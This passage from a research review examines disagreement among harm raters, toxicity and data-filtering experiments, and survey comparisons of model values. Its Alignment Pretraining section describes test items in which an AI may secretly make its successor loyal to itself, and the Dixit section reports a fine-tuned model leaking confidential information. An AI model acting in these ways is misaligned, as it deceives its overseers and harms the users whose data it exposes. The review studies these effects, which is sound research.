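Everyone who rated the PluriHarms requests lived in the United States, so raters from different countries could differ more than these raters did. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found only eight safety datasets that recorded both the demographics and the countries of their raters. They placed each rater in a cultural zone, using a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel based on the World Values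 Survey.

For most of the datasets, they then separated the sources of variation with a model of this form:

rating = overall average + rater's tendency + item's tendency + remainder

The rater's tendency is how severe that person is across all items, and the item's tendency is how harmful people in general find it. The remainder includes one person's reaction to one specific item, as well as inconsistency. If culture explains why some raters are more severe than others, adding the cultural zone to the model should reduce the variation between raters.

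Culture accounted for only about 5 per cent of the difference between severe and lenient raters on average, about as much as age, gender and ethnicity together. In six of the eight datasets, adding culture to a model that already included demographics improved its predictions. Culture therefore has a real effect, but most of the difference is among people in the same cultural zone.

Datasets differ greatly in how much the rater matters compared with the item. The table gives the variance from each source for three datasets. The rows use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

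| Dataset | Between raters | Between items | Between topics or types of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3: offensive comments, raters in 21 countries | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| DICES-990: chatbot conversations, raters in the US and India | 3.57 | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| CREHate: hateful posts, raters of five nationalities | 0.53 | 4.29 | – |

In CREHate, the post accounts for about eight times as much of the variation in ratings as the rater's severity does. In D3, the rater's severity accounts for as much as the comment and its topic combined, and the unexplained variation, at 1.11, is larger than all of these together. In the chatbot conversations, the rater accounts for more than twice as much as the conversation and type of harm, but the statistical model already adjusted for experts' judgments of how harmful each conversation was, which lowers the figure for the conversation and type of harm. A single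 statement about how much people agree on harm would therefore be misleading.

An effect that is small on average can still change the judgment of particular items. The researchers divided countries into four groups by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression. They then looked for items that a majority in exactly one group would probably call unsafe. About 10 per cent of items met this test, or about 3 per cent when the researchers required a probability above 0.7 instead of 0.5. Some groups had only three raters for an item, so chance must account for some of these cases.

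One comment expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church and asked how long it would take to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found the comment harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. A majority vote of all 13 raters would label the comment safe and hide one group's unanimous objection.

Language models cannot yet reliably replace such raters. The models that Saakyan and colleagues tested could not consistently predict the judgments of the four groups in D3. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) reports high reliability among models acting as raters, which is therefore not evidence that people agree.

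### What happens when training keeps the disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, studied how people disagree and how training on their ratings affects a model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated the replies to five requests from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. All the requests concerned gender, and the replies came from a model without safety training, so problematic replies were common.

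Raters disagreed in 85.3 per cent of cases, but the study counted any difference on the five-point scale as disagreement, and about three people rated each reply. By that measure, disagreement can be high even when raters roughly agree. Suppose three raters roughly agree that a reply deserves a 3, and each gives it a 3 half the time, a 2 a quarter of the time and a 4 a quarter of the time. They would choose the same number only 16 per cent of the time, so the study would count them as disagreeing in 84 per cent of cases.

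Krippendorff's alpha is a better guide. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For toxicity it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, so people in the same group agreed more than chance would predict, but not closely.

Some differences between groups were systematic. Men rated replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and about 21 per cent less stereotyped. Conservatives rated them about 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44 per cent more than White participants. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than the rating itself. Only gender significantly affected toxicity ratings. Politics and ethnicity affected ratings of sensitivity and emotional awareness, which are closer to matters of taste than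 to harm.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven small models on the ratings, using direct preference optimization, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. They compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. The table shows the change in toxicity relative to a model without this training, so lower numbers mean less toxic replies.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
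| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than taking the majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information. Part of the advantage could come from having more data, since keeping every rating supplies about three ratings per reply, and requiring full agreement discards roughly 85 per cent of the replies. But averaging leaves only one number per reply, as the majority vote does, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that the strength of an objection matters. If two people give a reply 3 for toxicity and one gives it 5, the average reflects the stronger objection, which the majority vote discards.

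Simplifying the rating scale had a similar effect. Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the researchers converted the same ratings to yes or no. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, a smaller gap than the 0.084 between keeping every rating and taking the majority vote.

These comparisons measure toxicity as scored by another model. A less toxic model is not necessarily closer to what its raters value, and nobody asked the dissenting raters whether they preferred the model trained on their ratings. The experiment is therefore evidence about how to remove harm more effectively, but it gives little information about the residual divergence.

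### Agreed and contested harm

These studies support distinguishing between agreed and contested harms. A harm is agreed when a large majority in every relevant group judges the content harmful, and contested when people or groups disagree about whether it is harmful.

People are most likely to agree that direct help with violence, serious crime or the abuse of children is harmful. The evidence for this is limited because researchers have concentrated on disputed cases. Only about five of the 150 PluriHarms requests came from the top two levels of harm, and the instructions had already told raters how to score one extreme example. Still, harm ratings rose with immediate physical danger, and raters disagreed mostly about requests below the top two levels.

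Contested harms include insults to religion, stereotypes, sexual material, partisan claims and practical information about risky subjects. The topic alone does not determine which kind of harm is involved. For example, a request for a method of self-harm and a question about the academic literature on self-harm share a topic, but only the question has an obvious legitimate use.

Describing content as "clearly harmful" is incomplete without saying who judged it, how large a majority agreed and what the content was for. A developer can reasonably use the phrase for agreed harms without consulting every group of users. When groups disagree about whether something is harmful, the developer is choosing between them, even if all the developer does is set a classifier's threshold.

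The earlier result that a perfect filter never increases the distance between a model and its users assumed that users want no harmful replies. That assumption is roughly true for harms people agree on but can fail for contested ones, so the result may not hold for those.

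## Training experiments that remove harmful text

Researchers test how a filter affects a model by training similar models with and without the text that the filter deletes, then comparing them. If nothing else differs, the comparison shows the filter's effect. Researchers have mostly compared harmful behaviour, such as how often a model writes insults, and capability, such as how well it answers exam questions.

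### Early detoxification

In 2021, much of the research on harmful output concerned toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or threatening language. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used four methods to reduce toxicity in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. One method trained the model further on comments that people had labelled harmless. The other three steered or screened its output without changing its parameters.

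The researchers then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in what they call White-aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity also rose more on tweets in African American English. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity on these tweets was about three times as high as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English, and another steering method at its strongest settings raised that ratio to nearly 400.

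Crowdworkers compared how the original and detoxified models continued 100 tweets, half in each dialect. They found the detoxified models less toxic but more likely to change the subject, especially after a tweet in African American English. Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods relied on. Labellers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so the methods learned to avoid both the dialect and mentions of minorities.

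The study measured harmful behaviour and capability, but not which model speakers of either dialect preferred. Still, a model that changes the subject when people write in their own dialect is unlikely to give them the answer they prefer.

### Filtering before training

Only one of those four methods changed the model, and it did so after pretraining. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested filtering the pretraining data. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages already filtered with a word list. For some of the models, they first deleted every page that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier.

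The test prompts came from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of sentence openings from the web. Each model continued each opening 25 times. The table gives the percentage of openings for which the classifier rated at least one continuation as probably toxic.

| Model | Pages kept | After harmless openings | After toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further filtering | 100 | 44 | 87 |
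| Threshold 0.2 | 85 | 28 | 63 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57 | 20 | 56 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22 | 17 | 41 |
| No further filtering, but with an output filter | 100 | 5 | 31 |

Filtering clearly reduced toxicity, and human raters agreed. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) also found lower toxicity with a different filter, which used a language model to identify the text to delete. But in Welbl and colleagues' test, a simple output filter that sampled up to four continuations reduced toxicity more than deleting 78 per cent of the training pages did.

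After the strongest interventions, when the classifier rated a continuation as very likely toxic, the human raters usually considered it harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2 per cent of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that the classifier scored above 0.5. Continued filtering with such a classifier would increasingly remove mentions of gay people instead of abuse.

Filtering also reduced capability, which Welbl and colleagues measured mainly by loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Loss is higher when a model predicts text badly. The strictest filter raised loss to roughly that of an unfiltered model a third of the size. It raised loss by 7 per cent on the least toxic pages and 34 per cent on the most toxic.

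Filtering also worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but afterwards it predicted text about the women less well than text about the men. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, but it had the largest increase in loss. Loss rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, as in Xu and colleagues' study. Continuations of both kinds of tweets became less toxic. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters' average toxicity score fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English.

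A filter can block nearly all answers of a kind that some users want while raising the loss only slightly. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter lets through at least a share ε of every kind of text, it cannot raise the loss on a text of n tokens by more than −ln(ε)/n per token. A filter that blocked 99 of every 100 passages about female actors would therefore raise the loss on a 100-token passage by at most 0.046 per token. For comparison, the strictest pretraining filter raised the loss on the least toxic pages by 0.17.

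Part of the lost capability may come from training on less text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this with small models, using a corpus in which 3.39 per cent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences significantly reduced the models' scores on tests of bias and slightly reduced performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced performance just as much but did not reduce bias to the same extent. In this case, then, the smaller corpus accounted for the drop in performance. The measures were again harmful behaviour and capability.

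### Whether a model needs to see toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that models trained on text filtered for toxicity were worse at identifying toxic language and at answering questions in most subject areas. A developer who considers only the base model therefore has to choose between lower toxicity and greater capability.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead studied models after post-training, the steps that follow pretraining. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of text from C4 and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, to make up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total.

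Li and colleagues hypothesize that a model represents a concept such as toxicity roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activity. When there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, so suppressing one concept disturbs others. The researchers measured a concept's overlap as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept overlapped less with the others as its share of the training data grew. In the language models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activity also detected toxicity more accurately when the training data included text from 4chan.

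Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it writes. The table gives average toxicity scores out of 100 on openings from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan | 10 per cent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
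| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Direct preference optimization | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment to reduce toxicity, the model trained on 4chan data was much more toxic than the model trained without it. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the other model. With preference optimization or weak steering, the two models had almost the same loss, so the 4chan model was less toxic without being less capable. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss more than the other model's. The benefit was greatest when 4chan made up around 10 to 15 per cent of the training data, and shrank above that.

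Li and colleagues call this a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, but models this small can't support so strong a conclusion. They also relied on Perspective API, the classifier that often disagreed with people in Welbl and colleagues' study. A model can lower its score by avoiding either abuse or the names of minorities, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Still, the experiment, which measured harmful behaviour and capability, is good evidence that the least toxic base model does not always become the least toxic assistant.

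### Removing knowledge

Other developers filter text to keep a model from learning, for example, how to make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as effective against some unwanted capabilities. But if models need to see harmful text to learn not to produce it, a filtered model might be harder to train to refuse questions about weapons.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that the effect of filtering training data depends on how the filter works. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For some models, they removed every document classified as medical from the training data. For others, they kept the documents but replaced the individual medical tokens with a placeholder.

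Removing tokens was far more effective than removing whole documents. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, while their scores outside medicine and biology barely changed.

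The researchers then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other requests notably more often. The model trained without medical documents refused other requests almost as often as medical ones. Another model, which read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them, refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

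Rathi and Radford argue that this result seems to contradict Li and colleagues' only because the tasks are different. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect words it has never learned. Toxic language consists largely of ordinary words in hurtful combinations, so a model has to have learned how people combine those words to recognize it. As evidence, Rathi and Radford found that filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

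That limitation matters for contested harms. A model that has learned nothing about self-harm could refuse every question on the subject, but would probably struggle to tell a request for a method from a question about the academic literature. People also express values mostly in ordinary words, so deleting tokens is unlikely to remove a moral outlook as cleanly as it removes medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford measured capability and refusal, and did not test this.

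### Filtering stories about misbehaving AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied text that describes AI systems. The web contains many stories and articles about AI that deceives people or seizes power. A model told that it is an AI might predict text in which it behaves the same way.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they used a word list to remove most text about AI. They removed a document if it contained certain terms, such as "HAL 9000" or the name of an AI company, or if it combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "kills". The list flagged 9.3 per cent of the main pretraining text, which the researchers replaced with repeated samples of the rest to keep the total amount the same. They designed the list to miss as little as possible, so it also removed many ordinary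 technical documents.

For other models, the researchers added artificial documents, making up about 1 per cent of the training data. Each described an AI in a high-stakes situation choosing either the aligned or the misaligned action, and gave the AI's reasons.

The main test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question described a situation and offered an aligned action and a misaligned one designed to be tempting. In one example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current AI's goals. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions whose situations were covered by the artificial documents.

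| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, told it is an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 35 | 41 |
| Filtered | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Unfiltered, with aligned examples | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| Filtered, with aligned examples | 4 | 16 | 11 |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned examples | 51 | 27 | 27 |

Filtering reduced the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 31 per cent. Adding aligned examples without filtering reduced it to 9 per cent. The rate also fell on questions that the artificial documents didn't cover, from 40 per cent to 22 per cent with filtering and to 6 per cent with aligned examples.

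Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. Tice and colleagues report that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared afterwards, but this applies to models that had also received aligned examples. Those models' rates were already low, so the filter had little to improve. Without the aligned examples, the gap shrank from 14 points to 4, entirely because the unfiltered model improved.

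That narrowing may be partly due to the wording of the test. The questions for the base models began with a statement that the model was an AI, but the standard questions after post-training did not. When the researchers told the post-trained models that they were AI assistants, the gap was still 10 points. The filter therefore still seems to have an effect after post-training in the situation it was meant for. Tice and colleagues do not explain why post-training changed the unfiltered model but not the filtered one.

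Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI (last row) made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the unfiltered model. This resembles Li and colleagues' finding that exposure to bad text can make later training more effective. But exposure doesn't always help: when the researchers added the misaligned examples only near the end of pretraining, the rate of misaligned choices after post-training was about 45 per cent.

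The unfiltered model was the most inclined to choose answers by their position, which pulls its score towards 50 per cent and may explain part of its gap from the filtered model. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so always choosing the first option would score 50 per cent, the same as random guessing. They trained only one model on most of the mixtures, so the error margins reflect changes in the wording of the questions, not chance differences between training runs.

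The experiment mainly measured harmful behaviour, by a standard the researchers set. Filtering alone lowered the average score on seven capability tests only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.48. The team also gave the models personality questionnaires, which come closer to measuring values but don't show whether a model's answers match those its users favour. The models differed little in traits such as openness and agreeableness. The filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as narcissism, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and so answered closer to chance. Post-training removed most of the differences.

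### Traits that survive filtering

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and they can filter this text too. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on artificial records of an AI agent carrying out tasks. Some of the records included harmful actions. Dixit then measured how often the fine-tuned model leaked confidential information in an unrelated scenario.

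| Fine-tuning data | Runs with a leak (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 |
| Public records of tool use | 7.3 |
| Records written to be harmless | 15.5 |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9 |
| The same records with the harmful actions removed | 24.6 |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Something else in those records must have passed on the trait, perhaps the choice of words or the order of the steps, and Dixit could not determine which. Earlier research had found that one model can pass a trait to another even through sequences of numbers.

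The result, which measures harmful behaviour, comes from one model and one version of the scenario, and other tests found no scheming in any of the models. But it weakens the assumption that a filter leaves only neutral text. The remaining text reflects whoever or whatever wrote it, and a model can learn from that.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measured the residual divergence with and without the filter, so they don't show whether pretraining filters widen it, narrow it or leave it unchanged. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) made a closer comparison, but it removed models' refusals rather than harmful training text. The models' positions on Taiwan were mostly the same before and after that edit, although one model's position shifted.

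The missing experiment would compare two models that differ only in whether a filter removed harmful text before pretraining. A third model, trained after deleting the same amount of text at random, would separate the effect of the filter from the effect of a smaller corpus, as in the BabyLM study. All three would receive the same post-training. Researchers would then give each model everyday requests with several permitted answers, repeating each request many times, and ask a sample of users which answers they favour. Comparing the distance between each model's answers and users' preferences, for the whole sample and for each group, would show whether the filter had moved the model towards or away from its users, and which users.

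Cost is one obstacle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow. But Tice and colleagues estimate that training each of their models from start to finish cost about $35,000, which many research groups can afford. They have released the models, so others could already put such requests to a filtered and an unfiltered version. This would be only a partial test, because the filter removed text about AI, not abuse or sexual material.

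## Opinion surveys and value benchmarks put to models

Pollsters have asked people in many countries what they think about religion, abortion, authority and trust. Researchers can put the same questions to a finished model and compare its answers with people's. They usually can't tell what a harm filter changed, because they have no unfiltered version of the model. But they can measure how far the model's answers are from those of a real population, on questions where nearly every answer is permitted.

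### How a survey comparison works

The researcher gives the model a poll question and asks it to choose one of the options. A population's answers are spread over the options, so the researcher also needs the model's probability for each one, which the methods described earlier can supply. Asking the model to state percentages is convenient, but the percentages may reflect what it has learned about public opinion rather than how it would answer a user.

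The researcher then computes a distance between the two sets of probabilities. Total variation distance ignores the order of the options, which matters when they form a scale. The Wasserstein distance takes it into account by multiplying each amount of probability that has to move by the number of steps it has to move. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, turn this distance into a score and average it over all the questions:

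alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options. The score is 1 if the answers match exactly and 0 if the model and the people are at opposite ends of the scale.

Here is an invented example, for a question about how important religion is:

| | Very | Rather | Not very | Not at all | Total variation distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | – |
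| Model A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Equal shares | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

All three alternatives have the same total variation distance from the people's answers. Model A scores higher than model B because its error is between neighbouring options. The last row shows that a model that spread its answers equally across the options, and so expressed no opinion, would still score 0.83. An alignment score therefore means little until we compare it with the score for another country, another model or a simple guess.

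### The World Values Survey and its map

Most of these studies take their human answers from the World Values Survey, which has run in seven waves since 1981. The latest wave that Liu and colleagues used covers 66 countries and territories, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The organizers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15 per cent of a country's population speaks as a first language. Some researchers combine the survey with the similar European Values Study.

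Inglehart and Welzel's map, which Saakyan and colleagues used to group raters by culture, summarizes the answers on two dimensions. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Countries at the traditional end place more weight on religion, respect for authority and national pride. The second runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance, trust, political participation and personal wellbeing.

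Researchers who place models on this map typically use ten measures. Eight cover happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. The other two are indexes of post-materialism and autonomy. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combinations of these measures that vary most between countries, and uses them to reduce each country's ten averages to two coordinates. The researchers apply the same weights to the model's answers.

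The result is easy to read, but two models can have the same position and still disagree on individual questions. A country's position is also an average, so it doesn't show how much its people disagree.

### The first comparisons

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared language models' survey answers with those of demographic groups in the United States. They took the probabilities a model gave to the answer options and used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far these were from each group's answers. They found that training on human feedback moved models towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off Americans. One of OpenAI's newer models trained this way matched the US public as a whole less closely than the company's earlier base model did. But two of the generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion,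 as Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell note in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025).

This is the closest the survey studies come to comparing models before and after safety training. But training on human feedback also teaches a model to be helpful and to write in a certain style, and either of those could have caused the shift instead. The result shows that a later training stage can move a model's answers away from a population's, but not that removing harmful content did so.

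Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries later in 2023, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They asked Claude questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. Its default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Differences remained when they told the model to answer as someone from a particular country. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not bring the answers closer to those of speakers of those languages.

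In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map with 107 countries. The models fell near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and the researchers thought the training data was the reason. Telling a model which culture to represent brought it closer to some countries, but for others it made no difference or worsened the match.

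### A comparison with 66 countries

Liu and colleagues asked eight models 144 opinion questions from the World Values Survey and had each one give a percentage for every option. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment, at 0.86, and every model's alignment varied considerably between countries. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, but 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar, and it was not especially close to China.

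Even an uninformative answer can score well, so Liu and colleagues also used a more demanding standard, which was how well the average of people's answers worldwide matched each country. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as this average did, and it matched some other developed countries better than the average did. For most countries, including Egypt, Myanmar and Libya, the worldwide average was closer to local opinion than the model's stated opinions were.

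The language of the question made a difference. The table gives the average alignment of the eight models with two countries.

| Instructions to the model | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Answer as someone from the country | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| The same, with five examples of real answers | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

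Switching to the local language helped about as much as naming the country in English. It improved the match in more than 82 per cent of the 240 combinations of model, country and instructions that Liu and colleagues tried. Someone who simply writes in Chinese hasn't told the model which viewpoint to adopt, so the language effect is part of the model's default behaviour. Tests in English may overstate the divergence that people who write in other languages experience.

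This finding conflicts with Durmus and colleagues, who saw no benefit from translation. They tested one earlier model and read the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, whereas Liu and colleagues asked for percentages. Newer models may respond to language differently, or they may have become better at describing a country's opinions when the language of the question suggests which country is meant.

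### Does the survey measure the model or the question?

People's answers to surveys also depend on the wording. The concern with models is that the wording may matter more than any stable tendency in the model. In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested this with 12 models and the ten measures that Tao and colleagues had used. They wrote 30 versions of the instructions, in neutral, friendly and combative tones. They also repeated one version ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

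ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with a calculable ratio (42 per cent), and the highest was 5.56. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so on two, so a larger model was not necessarily more reliable.

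Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between countries, but moved another model by only 0.1. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different score under 25 of 29 alternative wordings. A researcher who used only one wording could report any of these answers as the model's opinion.

Even so, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map were in the self-expression half under neutral instructions. These included models developed in the United States, France and China. On average, the friendly and combative tones moved them further in the same direction. Their positions on the other dimension varied from −1.7, on the traditional side, to 4.0, far on the secular side.

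The count of 49 may be off in either direction. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two kinds of noise together, which exaggerates the total if the two are independent. For example, if each is 0.6 and the variation between models is 1, their ratio is 1.2, but the usual way of combining independent errors gives √(0.6² + 0.6²), or 0.85, and the pair would pass. They also could not fully measure chance variation in the commercial models and recorded it as zero for Claude, which would understate the total.

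A more basic limitation is that the ratio compares noise with differences between models, not with the difference between a model and a population. If every model rated the justifiability of homosexuality 9 or 10 out of 10, and people in some country averaged 3, the ratios could be high because the models barely differed from one another, even though they were all clearly far from that country's average. A high ratio is therefore a good reason not to rank models, but a weaker reason to doubt that they differ from a given population.

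The instructions also told the models that they were human, and most versions specified an average or typical human. This is closer to asking the models to imitate a person than to observing their default behaviour. Most of the models were small, and GPT-4o is old by late-2026 standards, so the noise in the newest models could be different.

### Refusals remove some of the evidence

Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two of the 12 models because those models refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the instructions. AceGPT-7B, a model intended for Arabic speakers, consistently refused the question about national pride. Countries differ a great deal on these questions.

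Refusals make it hard to measure how far models still diverge from their users' values after safety training. If researchers drop the refused questions, they compare models only on the remaining questions, which may be less divisive. If they count a refusal as a neutral answer, they credit the model with an opinion it didn't give. Some users may want an assistant to stay out of the abortion debate, but a survey of people's own views on abortion doesn't measure how many do.

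Rewording a question to avoid refusals can cause other problems. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, that question became the noisiest of the ten. Restoring the original wording lowered its median ratio from 1.45 to 0.95.

### Order, scales and the missing neutral option

Khan and colleagues tested five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions with answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation of countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

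They also instructed the models to answer as people from particular countries. With one set of instructions, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the distance between people in different countries. Optimizing the instructions on real examples reduced the ratio to 1.94. Even then, people from another country were closer on average to a country's opinions than a model told to represent it. This is evidence about steerable pluralism, though, and a model that is bad at imitating people on request could still have acceptable default answers.

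They also tested whether a model's match with a culture on some dimensions predicts its match on others. When they used only a few dimensions, the prediction was close to chance. The same was true of the human data, so this result is a reason to ask more questions, not evidence of a defect specific to models.

The clearest example of response format changing a result comes from tests of how GPT-4o values human lives. Earlier researchers made it choose between saving people in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues reproduced a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale that forced a preference, but when they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

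Both results may be real. A forced choice can reveal a slight tendency that the model doesn't show when it has a neutral option. But in ordinary use people rarely make an assistant rank nationalities, so the version with the neutral option is better evidence of default behaviour. Khan and colleagues don't think survey methods are fundamentally invalid, and they accept that models may have stable preferences in narrower circumstances.

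### A good average with the wrong structure

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, examined two choices that researchers often make without much comment: whether the model gives only a number or explains its reasoning first, and whether to take the single most probable output or sample many, as assistants normally do. The study put 143 questions to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

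For a Mistral model that explained its reasoning, the mean squared difference from US answers was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with the most probable output. By comparison, the difference between people in the United States and the United Kingdom was 0.009, and the difference between Germany and Iran, the largest between any two countries in the study, was 0.069. Depending on the method, then, the same model looked either like another Western country or further from Americans than any two of the countries were from each other. Libovický recommends at least 100 samples, while most earlier studies used between one and ten.

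The study also tested whether a model's answers to different questions correlate as people's do. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in society are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, for people and for repeated runs of each model, then measured the distance between the two sets of correlations. This distance was about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between countries. The Mistral setup with the best average match gave answers that were much more strongly correlated than people's.

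This is a version of the problem with averages described earlier. A model might match the public on religion and on family life separately, but rarely combine views on the two as real people do. It would then represent users with an unusual mixture of views poorly, and measuring its distance from the public on each question would not show this.

### What survives

The studies agree more on the direction of the difference than on its size. Tao and colleagues found GPT models on the self-expression side of the map, and Nguyen and Ahmad found the same for ten models under neutral instructions. Liu and colleagues, who used many more questions and obtained probabilities differently, found models closer to the United States than to Egypt or Myanmar. This agreement is meaningful, but the studies aren't fully independent, because they all relied on the World Values Survey and made their main comparisons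 in English.

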